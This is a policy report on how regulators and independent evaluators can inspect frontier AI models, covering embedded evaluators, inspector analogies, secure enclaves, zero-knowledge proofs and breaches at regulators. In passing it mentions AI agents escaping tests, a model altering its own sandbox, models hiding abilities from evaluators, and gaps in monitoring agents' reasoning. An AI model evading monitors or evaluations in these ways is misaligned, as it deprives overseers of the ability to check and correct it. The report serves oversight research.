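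Apollo has argued that an independent group can read sensitive material and report only its conclusion. This keeps the material secret, but readers must rely on the evaluator's competence and honesty. A regulator would be better able to judge the conclusion if it could read the full version, but none of the publication rules above provides for that.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood when they investigated the Hugging Face breach. He wrote that OpenAI told him orally it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that talking to METR was his job. He believed the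 real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. OpenAI told Wang that she had looked at an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She said she had once needed access to that inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove the access. All three thought the dismissals would frighten colleagues away from outside evaluators.

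OpenAI denied that it dismisses people for raising concerns. It said the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond their contact with an outside evaluator. In a statement to the Wall Street Journal, which appears in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company said its investigation had confirmed this. It also said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, including to keep working with outsiders. OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

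On either account, embedded evaluation needs clear rules for employees as well as evaluators. If OpenAI is right, its own staff leaked information through a channel the company had opened. If the researchers are right, an employee can lose a job for answering an evaluator's questions too fully. Written rules about what staff may share would reduce both risks. The law currently gives employees little help. California's frontier-AI law, SB 53, protects certain safety employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people within the company, but it does not mention private evaluators.

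### Inspectors who stay

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at power plants in 1978 and extended the programme after the Three Mile Island accident the following year. Most sites now have at least two. Under the NRC's rules, a plant must give an inspector the same immediate access as a regular employee once the inspector has shown identification and followed the plant's security and safety measures. The plant must also provide a free office, and its employees may not warn one another that the inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to.

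The NRC's arrangement is close to what Apollo wants, but it is backed by law. A plant cannot choose its inspectors or end their stay, and the NRC can fine it or suspend its licence. Another rule forbids the operator from punishing an employee for giving the NRC information about safety. The NRC normally moves inspectors after seven years at most, to keep them from growing too friendly with a plant's staff.

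Even so, resident inspectors can miss a serious problem. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor. Only a thin inner lining still held back the high-pressure cooling water. The leak had gone on for years while resident inspectors worked at the site. An NRC review found that the agency had not put together information it already had. The operator also admitted that its employees had made false statements to the NRC, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million.

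Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom American regulators place in large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) can look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in the bank's London office lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important information out of its reports to the OCC. But the OCC had also failed to follow up on reports showing that the traders had broken the bank's risk limits.

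Familiarity was a problem too. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia professor, to review its supervision. In 2009 he reported that examiners were too deferential to the banks and often reluctant to challenge them. One person he interviewed thought that new examiners began to see things the bank's way within three weeks.

These cases make six people look like a small team for a frontier developer. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with the internal documents. But 65 examiners did not prevent JPMorgan's losses, and at Davis-Besse the NRC already had useful information. More evaluators would help only if someone also followed up on their findings. Apollo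 Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that embedding may achieve little if findings do not affect the company's decisions.

### The Huawei centre

Britain's arrangement with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, was a closer equivalent to an AI evaluation. In 2010 the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, where engineers examined the software for equipment used in British networks. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, but they needed British security clearances. From 2014 an oversight board led by a senior official from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, published yearly reports on the centre's work.

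The engineers could read Huawei's source code, the text that programmers write, but a telephone network runs a version that other software has translated into machine instructions. To check that the two matched, the centre had to do its own translation of the source code and compare the result with the program Huawei had supplied. Huawei's process for building its software was so complicated that the centre could not reliably reproduce it. In 2018 the board reported that it could not be confident that the engineers had examined the same code that was running in British networks.

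The centre's engineers still identified serious faults in how Huawei wrote software, and the board reported them publicly even though Huawei funded the centre. In one product, the engineers found 70 full copies of a common encryption library, in four different versions. By 2019 the board could offer only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. The following year, the government decided to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks by the end of 2027, mainly because new American sanctions had made its future equipment harder to assess.

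AI evaluators also have trouble matching what they test to what people use. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed an earlier weakness, but the institute could not confirm this.

An embedded evaluator with access to the servers could compare a hash of the model it tested with a hash of the model customers use. Secure hardware might eventually make that comparison more trustworthy. The safeguards would be harder to compare, because they include classifiers and settings that a company may change at any time. Apollo's four questions at OpenAI cover training, testing, internal use and whether dangerous reasoning would be detectable, so answering them does not require comparing the tested model with the public version.

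### Private evaluators without legal powers

A developer can end a voluntary arrangement, or narrow the next one, if it dislikes the results. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that the company could take back any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them.

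The lack of authority is the stronger objection. METR has shown that it will criticise Anthropic. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. But METR could not have made Anthropic hand over another document or stop using the model.

Commercial ties are a bigger worry with some of the other evaluators. On 18 September more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on the minimum conditions for independence. Under those conditions, AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings. Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture the same day. The two companies had formed a partnership in December 2025 to sell services based on Claude, so Accenture seems to fail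 the condition on other business. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

An evaluator can be funded by the industry without being compromised. Fees from nuclear operators fund most of the NRC's budget, and banks pay for the OCC's examiners through compulsory charges. It matters more that a plant or bank cannot choose its inspector or stop paying after a bad report. A shared fund of the kind Anthropic favours could offer similar protection if someone other than the developers assigned the evaluators.

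Embedding evaluators protects the weights fairly well but does less against insider risk, because METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, close to their methods and know-how. Anthropic's separation of the METR team reduces that risk, and OpenAI's escorts reduced it further in the summer. Both precautions have drawbacks; an escorted evaluator, for example, may hear less from employees. Federal inspectors face prosecution if they disclose trade secrets without authorisation. A private evaluator who steals secrets also commits a crime, but one who talks carelessly usually breaks only a contract.

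*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes from other industries to decide when a government should conduct audits itself. It finds that this depends on how dangerous the activity is, how sensitive the information is and how much it costs to verify a company's claims. Frontier AI is high on all three, so the paper recommends that public bodies take a direct part in grey-box and white-box evaluations. Private auditors under public supervision could handle black-box tests and reviews of a company's governance and security. Large jurisdictions might need hundreds of public staff.

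The arrangements of 2026 have developed in almost the opposite way. Private groups work inside the companies, while the British institute could not verify the safeguards on a model that was about to go on sale. The European Commission could change this by appointing independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, as Article 92 allows, and ordering employee-level access for them. The Commission cannot enter the developer's premises, so the developer would have to agree to host the experts, but a company worried about the security of its weights would have good reason to do so.

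## Access through controlled technical environments

A regulator usually wants to answer a specific question about a model, such as whether it can write a working exploit or whether the tested version is the one on sale, and seldom needs its own copy. Several technical designs let the regulator get the answer without seeing the weights, and some also hide the regulator's tests from the developer. The designs range from a live view of a screen to a mathematical proof, and those nearer the proof end reveal the least.

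The main argument for these designs is that thieves cannot steal material from a regulator that never held it. This protection matters more as more countries want to inspect the same model. If ten regulators each kept a copy of the weights, a thief would have ten more places to try. With these designs, all ten could check a single signed result instead. Some of the designs also hide the regulator's tests from the developer, which could otherwise train on them. A developer that objects to inspection because it would have to hand over its weights has a much weaker case if the regulator can get the same answer without them. The European Commission could probably order several of these arrangements already, because each of its access decisions sets the technical means and conditions.

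### Watching from a distance

Section 100 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, require an online service to take steps so that an authorised person can "view remotely" how its systems, features and algorithms work in real time. Ofcom can also order a company to run a test and can watch the results as they appear. It must use the power in proportion to its need for the information and give at least seven days' notice.

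Ofcom said in its consultation that it has no such powers in the other industries it regulates. Ofcom's final guidance of February 2025 gave more detail on when and how it may use tests and remote viewing, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025).

The Act covers services such as social networks and search engines, not an AI developer's sandbox, but the method would work there too. To check whether a sandbox is closed, a regulator could name some outside addresses and watch on a shared screen as an engineer tries to reach them from inside. The regulator would receive no files, and its computer would have no connection to the sandbox.

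The weakness is that the company prepares what the official sees. Seven days is enough time to fix a network rule, and the machine on the screen might not be the one that runs the tests. An official who chooses the commands during the session makes staging harder but can't rule it out. Anyone who breaks into the video call also sees what is on the screen, so this method is better suited to showing network settings than the record of a successful attack.

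### A machine in a locked room

An evaluator can learn much more by running tools on the model at a machine the developer owns, and still leave without a copy. American courts use a similar arrangement in patent cases. Under the model order of the federal court for northern California, the other side's experts read source code in a secured room, on a secured computer with no internet connection. They may not copy the code, except for limited paper printouts.

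Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, call the AI equivalent "de facto white-box" access. It would let an evaluator examine a model without copying its parameters, for example by changing its activations mid-run to see whether a suppressed behaviour appears, or by using gradients to look for a phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour.

Tlaie and Farrell prefer evaluations on the developer's premises because the developer keeps full control of access. They thought compulsory on-site evaluations were infeasible for now, since AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency and governments may suspect foreign inspectors of spying. Voluntary arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI have since shown that evaluators from private American groups can work inside an American company, though access for a foreign regulator's staff would be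 harder to arrange.

Most regulators will therefore have to work remotely. Tlaie and Farrell rate the risks by how capable an attacker must be and how much the danger depends on someone intending harm. Espionage by a well-funded state ranks highest on both scales, and an access key posted online by accident ranks lowest on both. Even a regulator with nothing that interests a foreign state has to guard against accidental leaks, because they don't require a skilled attacker.

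Limiting the connection speed is one of the cheapest defences listed. At one megabit per second, a terabyte of weights would take about three months to copy, which gives the developer time to notice. A one-megabyte test report could still be copied out in eight seconds.

### Keeping two secrets in one machine

In a locked room, the developer owns the machine and can read the evaluator's tests. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how a secure enclave is meant to hide the tests even from the machine's operator.

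The manufacturer puts secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses these to derive a private key that never leaves it, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so an operator who reads the memory sees only scrambled data.

The private key makes remote attestation possible. The system computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads, from the firmware up to the application. The chip signs the list of hashes together with a random number that the outsider just supplied, so the operator cannot pass off an old report as new. The outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. If the source code is public and always compiles to the same file, the outsider can build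 the software and calculate the correct hashes without trusting anyone else's.

Attestation lets the outsider verify which program will receive its data, but not that the program is harmless, so each side needs to read the code. That is awkward when the developer considers the code that runs its model a trade secret and the evaluator wants to hide its scoring method. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out the secret parts. The enclave then confirms that the hidden code uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

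### One evaluation, step by step

Google DeepMind tried this design in 2026 on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The evaluator was AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing. It used unpublished prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces benchmarks, on subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. No model had ever processed them. The nonprofit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that coordinates the two sides. An evaluation of this kind has seven steps:

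1. One side rents the enclave from a cloud company. The pilot used a machine on Google Cloud with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 graphics card. The side that rents the machine can switch it off but gets no other special power.
2. Both sides ask for the attestation and check the hashes before they send anything secret.
3. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange dummy versions of the model and the tests to practise on.
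4. The developer loads the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator loads the prompts and any scoring code. Both use encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
5. Each side reviews the other's code, with the secret parts blacked out. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
6. The enclave puts the prompts to the model. Neither side holds the memory key, which exists only in the hardware.
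7. The results go to whichever side the two agreed on, and the enclave shuts down, which destroys the memory key.

In the pilot, AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its staff grade them. AVERI never saw the weights, and Google never saw the prompts or answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

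*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) recommends double-blind evaluation especially for cybersecurity tests and for government evaluators. The pilot's design protects the weights and the tests much better than it protects the public from a leaked result, because it let the model's full answers leave the enclave. If a regulator tested a helpful-only model this way, the answers could include usable attack instructions, which would then be stored on the regulator's computers.

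The pilot also fell short of its design, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge. Google could not run the model using only open-source components, so AVERI agreed to proceed without being able to inspect all of the code. Outsiders could not fully rebuild the enclave's operating system, and Google's own service signed and verified the attestation report. An enclave is supposed to keep data from a cloud company that does not collude with the chip's manufacturer, but here the cloud company was also the developer under test. A regulator in a real dispute would want a different cloud company, or at least independent verification of the report.

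### Speed and scale

Trask and colleagues cite Nvidia's figure of less than 5 percent for the extra computing an enclave needs. The steps that people carry out take more time. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a 2024 trial in which OpenMined, Anthropic and the British institute tested GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on five rows of a biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and delivering the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and preparing and approving the computation took the rest. The model and the data were both public, so the trial put no secrets at risk.

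According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), such methods still needed large efficiency gains in January before they could work for frontier models. The Gemini pilot went further than GPT-2, but it ran on a single graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory. Holding a terabyte of weights would take at least 13 of these cards, and the enclaves would have to work together as one system. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between the cards might then reveal something about the model's design. The American testing office CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined on confidential evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

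### Signed results

An evaluator who ran a test in an enclave knows what happened, but another regulator would have to trust the evaluator's account. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an enclave that produces evidence of the test. The enclave hashes the model, the test code and the test data, signs the hashes together with the final score, and publishes the record in a public log. If the developer later claimed the score for a different model or an easier test, the hashes would not match.

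The developer can then serve the model to customers from another enclave, which stops if the model's hash doesn't match the audited model's. This enclave signs every reply, so a customer can check that the audited model produced it. During the audit, only a single score leaves the enclave, so dangerous answers don't leak. But a regulator can't tell from the score alone whether the model lacked an ability or refused to show it.

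Schnabl and colleagues tested the idea on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which they compressed to fit. Their Amazon enclaves had no graphics card, so the model produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics card. By their figures, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar processor without an enclave and $0.12 on the graphics card, which makes the enclave about 48 times as expensive as the graphics card. The paper's introduction gives a multiple of 21.7, but that matches the cost of the processor without an enclave relative to the graphics card. Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves with graphics cards to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

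### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) used such proofs to let a developer reveal chosen properties of its model and training data while keeping both secret. The developer first publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. It can then prove that a model with those weights gives a particular answer to a particular prompt.

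Many of these systems use a method called sumcheck. The developer turns the model's calculations into a claim that the values of a polynomial *g*, over all 2ⁿ combinations of *n* zeros and ones, add up to a total *H*. Checking every value would be as slow as running the model, so the two sides do the following:

1. The developer sends a polynomial in one variable, *s*(*X*), which it gets by leaving the first variable of *g* open and adding up over all the others.
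2. The regulator checks that *s*(0) + *s*(1) = *H*.
3. The regulator picks a random number *r*, and the developer must now prove in the same way that *s*(*r*) is the correct total for the remaining variables.
4. After *n* rounds, the claim is about the value of *g* at a single random point, which the regulator checks against the commitments.

For a trillion values, this takes about 40 rounds. A developer that starts with a false total has to keep sending wrong polynomials, and it avoids detection only if a random number is one of the few points where a wrong polynomial agrees with the right one. The random numbers come from such a large range that this almost never happens. Random masking hides the intermediate values, which makes the proof zero-knowledge.

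Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for provable inference, on 2 November 2026. It tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one H100 card can process about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on a 24-thread processor. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

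At that speed, a developer could prove a test of 10,000 such requests in about 26 hours on one graphics card. Proving every reply to customers would be much harder, because the proofs need roughly 70 to 95 times as much graphics-card time as normal operation.

FlashProve handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, far too few for an agent working through a long hacking test. It hides the model's weights but not its architecture, and the time it takes to produce a proof might leak information about the weights.

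The biggest practical problem is that FlashProve proves the output of a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers and always picks the most likely next token. Commercial models normally use decimal fractions, and small rounding differences can change a word. Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that the whole-number version's choice differed from the ordinary model's at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. Even at the lower rate, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout if the differences were independent. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number version at every position. A developer would therefore have to serve the whole-number version, or the regulator would have to accept a looser check.

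Solberg's own system proves complete replies from models with about 32 billion parameters, but it isn't zero-knowledge, so it would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) saves effort by committing to the whole calculation and then proving only a random sample of the model's layers. The method worked on a 70-billion-parameter model, but a small sample does not authenticate the whole answer.

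In all of these proof systems, the developer sees the prompts because it runs the model on them. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by making the developer commit to the weights before the auditor chooses the questions. The developer cannot adapt that model to the test, but it could train the next one on the same questions. An auditor would therefore need new questions for each test, whereas an enclave can keep the old ones secret.

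| Prototype | Model | What the evaluator gets | Does the developer see the tests? | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-blind pilot (Trask and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | All the answers | No | Under 5 percent more computing (cited, not measured) |
| Attestable Audits (Schnabl and colleagues) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | One signed score | No | About 48 times the price of a graphics card |
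| zkLLMPoT (Liang and colleagues) | Up to 13 billion parameters | A score with a proof | Yes | 131 seconds at the largest size, for the main operations only |
| Sable (Solberg) | About 32 billion parameters | Answers with proofs that are not zero-knowledge | Yes | 41 to 50 times the normal computing time for one of the models |
| FlashProve (Help Net Security) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Answers with proofs | Yes | About 72 to 94 times the normal graphics-card time |

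### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid attestation or proof applies only to the model that the developer put into the enclave or committed to, which may not be the model it is using. A company that feared a bad result in a test for dangerous abilities could submit a weaker version, and every signature would still be correct. Trask and colleagues describe how to check the software in the enclave, but not how to compare the weights there with those used to serve Google's customers.

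Signed replies or FlashProve could close part of this gap. A regulator could pose as an ordinary customer, ask for proofs of a random sample of replies, and compare the commitment with that of the tested model. The developer would have to produce only a few proofs, which would make the method practical. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions a less demanding method, in which an outsider detects large changes to the weights from a model's answers alone, but notes that the limits of such methods are poorly understood. None of these methods would reveal an unreleased model that the developer uses only internally. Such models were one of Apollo's main reasons for wanting evaluators inside the company.

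Schnabl and colleagues also cite research from 2025 that weakened trust in some enclave hardware. They suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that a regulator can choose which signature to trust. This makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely, because the secrets are in several enclaves and breaking any one of those enclaves could expose them.

Enclaves and proofs are also poorly suited to open-ended investigation. Both sides have to agree on a computation before it runs, and in the 2024 trial, reaching agreement took most of half an hour for five rows of data. Investigators also have to follow leads that nobody foresaw. METR and Redwood, for example, could hardly have written a program in advance to find the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring.

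Hacking tests are also difficult to run in an enclave. The agent needs other machines to attack, but an enclave is secure partly because its programs can send so little out. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would stop at once if a model altered its own sandbox, since the hashes would no longer match. But the hashes record the software as it loads, so a later change in memory would not necessarily change the hashes.

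### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Arms inspectors face a similar problem and have mostly solved it without cryptography. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, a member state can request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state. Because the site may contain military or commercial secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, the inspectors receive *managed access*, meaning they negotiate with the inspected state over how much they may see in each place. The state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals relevant to the treaty.

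A state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern in another way. It might lift part of a shroud or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors' final report covers what they found and how much access and cooperation they received, so there is a record if a state hides something without offering a good substitute.

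Under the same rule, an AI developer could refuse to hand over its weights but would have to offer another way to answer the regulator's question, such as running the regulator's tests in an enclave. It could withhold its training methods if it showed that they were irrelevant to the regulator's concern. The EU's rules for AI models don't give developers this right to refuse or require them to offer an alternative.

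The Convention also allows random selection, in which inspectors choose a certain number of buildings and see only those. The same method would work well for test logs. The developer would first commit to the full set of logs by giving the regulator their hashes, and the regulator would then pick some to read on the developer's machines. If 10 of 200 runs contained a serious problem, a regulator that picked 40 at random would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing at least one of them. The developer would expose only a fifth of its logs, and it could not swap bad logs for clean ones after learning which the regulator had picked.

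Managed access is slow compared with how quickly software can be changed. The inspected state can wait up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site. Inspectors monitor vehicles leaving the site in the meantime, and chemicals tend to leave traces that a quick clean-up misses. Only the logs would show that a network rule had been corrected, so a similar procedure for AI would need a preservation order from the start. The Convention's procedure is also largely untested. States have practised challenge inspections, but no government is known to have requested a real one.

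The Chemical Weapons Convention lists particular chemicals, so inspectors can use an instrument that shows whether one of them is present and reveals nothing else about the sample. British and Norwegian researchers developed a similar device for nuclear warheads, a radiation detector that shows the inspector only a red or green light. They designed it together because each side had to trust the electronics. An AI regulator could build an equivalent for a specific test with an agreed pass mark, but it has no list of everything a dangerous model might do.

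## The record of breaches at regulators and evaluators

Secure enclaves, escorts and locked rooms take time and money, and whether they are worth it depends partly on how often people exploit access channels. Developers tend to treat the danger as serious, and supporters of the access-first procedure suspect them of exaggerating it. Both sides can cite real cases. Hackers have stolen confidential company files from regulators, spies have reached systems that telephone companies built for the police, and AI agents have escaped from tests. There is no publicly known case of a thief copying a frontier model's weights from a regulator or through an inspector's account, but until recently hardly any inspectors had that kind of access.

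### Company files on regulators' computers

American companies file their financial reports through EDGAR, a system run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They can first send a test filing to check that the system accepts the format, and some companies included real, unpublished earnings figures in these tests. In 2016 hackers exploited a flaw in the part of EDGAR that handled test filings. According to charges the SEC brought in 2019, traders used the stolen figures to buy and sell shares ahead of 157 earnings announcements and made at least $4.1 million. The SEC found and fixed the flaw in 2016 but did not learn until August 2017 that someone might have traded on the information.

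The European Medicines Agency was reviewing the first Covid-19 vaccines in December 2020 when it announced that it had suffered a cyberattack. Pfizer and BioNTech said the intruders had read documents from their application. The attack did not noticeably delay the agency's work, and it recommended their vaccine less than two weeks later. In January some of the stolen documents appeared online, including emails that the agency said the thieves had altered in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. Thieves could alter a stolen report on an AI model in the same way. A published hash of the original would let the regulator prove the alteration, though it would not stop people from believing the fake.

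CISA, the American agency that advises other bodies on cybersecurity, ran an online tool in which chemical plants described their dangerous substances and how they guarded them. In January 2024 an intruder got into the system through known flaws in networking equipment, a few days after CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect themselves against those flaws. CISA found no evidence that anyone had copied the plants' files, which it had encrypted. The law that let CISA require plants to submit security plans had expired six months earlier, but CISA still held the plans.

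### The bank regulator's email

The breach at the OCC, an American bank regulator, went unnoticed for much longer. The OCC (2025) said it learned on 11 February 2025 of unusual activity between an administrative account and OCC users' mailboxes. Hackers had been reading the email of more than 100 officials and employees, about 150,000 messages in all. According to Finextra, the OCC said some of the messages contained highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition, which it used in its examinations.

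Reports differ on when the hackers got in. S&P Global Market Intelligence (2025) gives May 2023 and credits Microsoft with alerting the OCC. Finextra gives June 2023. The law firm WBK's *OCC Reports Major Cybersecurity Breach to Congress* (2025) gives May 2024. The intrusion therefore lasted between nine and 21 months. In mid-April, two months after the discovery, the OCC (2025) wrote to bank chief executives that it was still working out which data the hackers had seen.

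After the OCC's email was breached, JPMorgan Chase and BNY stopped sending the agency information electronically because they feared for the security of their own networks, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025). Banking Dive reports that Bank of America also paused electronic sharing, but that Citi saw no need to because it had not been sending classified information by email. A former OCC enforcement official called the pause a fundamental challenge to the agency's authority to examine banks, according to GRC Report's *OCC Email Breach Prompts JPMorgan & BNY Mellon to Curb Data Sharing*.

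That seems too strong, because the banks objected to only one channel, and OCC examiners already worked inside the largest banks, where they could presumably go on reading files. Still, the banks acted without asking a court or the OCC for permission. If companies lose trust in a regulator, they may informally refuse its requests even where they have no legal right to. Citi's position suggests the simple precaution of agreeing on a safer channel before anything goes wrong.

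### Three attacks on the European Commission

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which confirmed three attacks on its systems in 2026. The Commission said that on 30 January it had found traces of the first attack on the system that manages its staff's mobile devices. The attackers may have seen some employees' names and phone numbers. The Commission contained the attack within nine hours.

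The second breach was more serious. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, traced it to a security tool that criminals had tampered with. The Commission installed the tool through a normal software update, and on 19 March the attackers obtained a key to one of its cloud accounts. The Commission's security staff received the first alerts on 24 March. Four days later, a criminal group published about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from the system that hosts the EU's public websites. The data came from up to 71 clients of the hosting service, at least 29 of them outside the Commission.

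One of the alerts was for unusually heavy network traffic, which supports the idea that defenders can notice large thefts. But a terabyte of model weights is only about 11 times as much data as these attackers took. The stolen key also gave control over other Commission accounts, although CERT-EU found no sign that anyone had used it to access them.

The third attack began in October. The Commission's security staff detected it on the 22nd, but the Commission confirmed it publicly only on 19 November, after Politico reported it. A spokesperson said the attackers had misused a publicly available AI tool, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). The attack disrupted several internal applications for about ten days, The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* reports.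 One was Sysper, which staff use for payslips and working hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026). In early December the Commission had still only partly restored some applications. EU officials suspected a China-backed group, but the Commission had not named anyone, according to 24 Chasa's *Хиляди служители на ЕК не могат да работят заради срив*.

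Early official statements about two of these attacks left out part of the damage. In March the Commission said that the attackers had collected only data that was already public, according to Agence Europe. CERT-EU later found names, email addresses and nearly 52,000 files of outgoing email, some of which may contain messages from members of the public. In November the spokesperson said there was no evidence of a breach affecting staff as a whole. Four days later the Commission warned outside users of its training website, EU Academy, that their names and email addresses had leaked, according to ABC News' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026). A developer with material on a Commission system would have been unwise to rely on the first announcement.

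None of the three attacks is known to have reached anything that an AI developer had supplied. The security of a public website or a payroll system is also weak evidence of how secure a dedicated evaluation system would be, if the AI Office builds one. But lists of employees' names and phone numbers help an attacker impersonate an official to get into an inspector's account, which is a valuable target.

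| Holder | What intruders could reach | How long they had access | From discovery to disclosure | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC, 2016 | Unpublished earnings figures | About five months | Roughly a year | At least $4.1 million in illegal trading profits |
| European Medicines Agency, 2020 | Vaccine applications and internal emails | Disputed | Unclear | Altered documents published online |
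| CISA, 2024 | Chemical plants' security plans | Up to three days | About five months until the plants received a formal notice | None found |
| OCC, 2023–25 | Emails about banks' finances | 9 to 21 months | Two weeks for a first notice, eight for the full seriousness | Banks restricted what they shared |
| European Commission, March 2026 | Data behind public websites | About six days | Three days | Personal data published |
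| European Commission, October 2026 | Internal databases and a training website | Unknown | Four weeks | Personal data leaked, applications offline |

The intruders in these cases went after information already on the regulator's systems. They are not known to have used a regulator's connection to break into a company, although JPMorgan and BNY worried about that. The record is therefore a good argument against giving regulators copies of weights or attack logs, but it provides much less evidence about the danger of letting an inspector work on the developer's machines.

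### Access built for the police

Telephone companies provide better evidence of what happens to access systems inside a company. Since 1994, a US law called CALEA has required them to build their networks so that police can tap a line with a court's permission. In November 2024, the FBI and CISA confirmed that hackers linked to the Chinese government, whom researchers call Salt Typhoon, had broken into several telecoms companies. The hackers stole call records and intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They also copied information about court-ordered requests from law enforcement. A foreign intelligence service could use that information to learn which of its agents the US had discovered.

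The agencies did not claim that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems. The hackers may have entered the networks some other way and found those systems once inside. If so, the case shows that an access system is worth stealing from, but not that it is the least secure way into a network.

A Greek case is closer to what AI developers fear. From 2004 to 2005, unknown intruders tapped about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including the prime minister's. They switched on interception functions that the equipment maker had built in for lawful wiretaps. Vodafone Greece had not bought the software for using these functions, so it had little reason to monitor their use.

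In 2015, Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues drew on the Greek case in *Keys Under Doormats*, a paper by 15 computer scientists and security experts. They opposed proposals to give the police guaranteed access to encrypted messages and devices, for three technical reasons:

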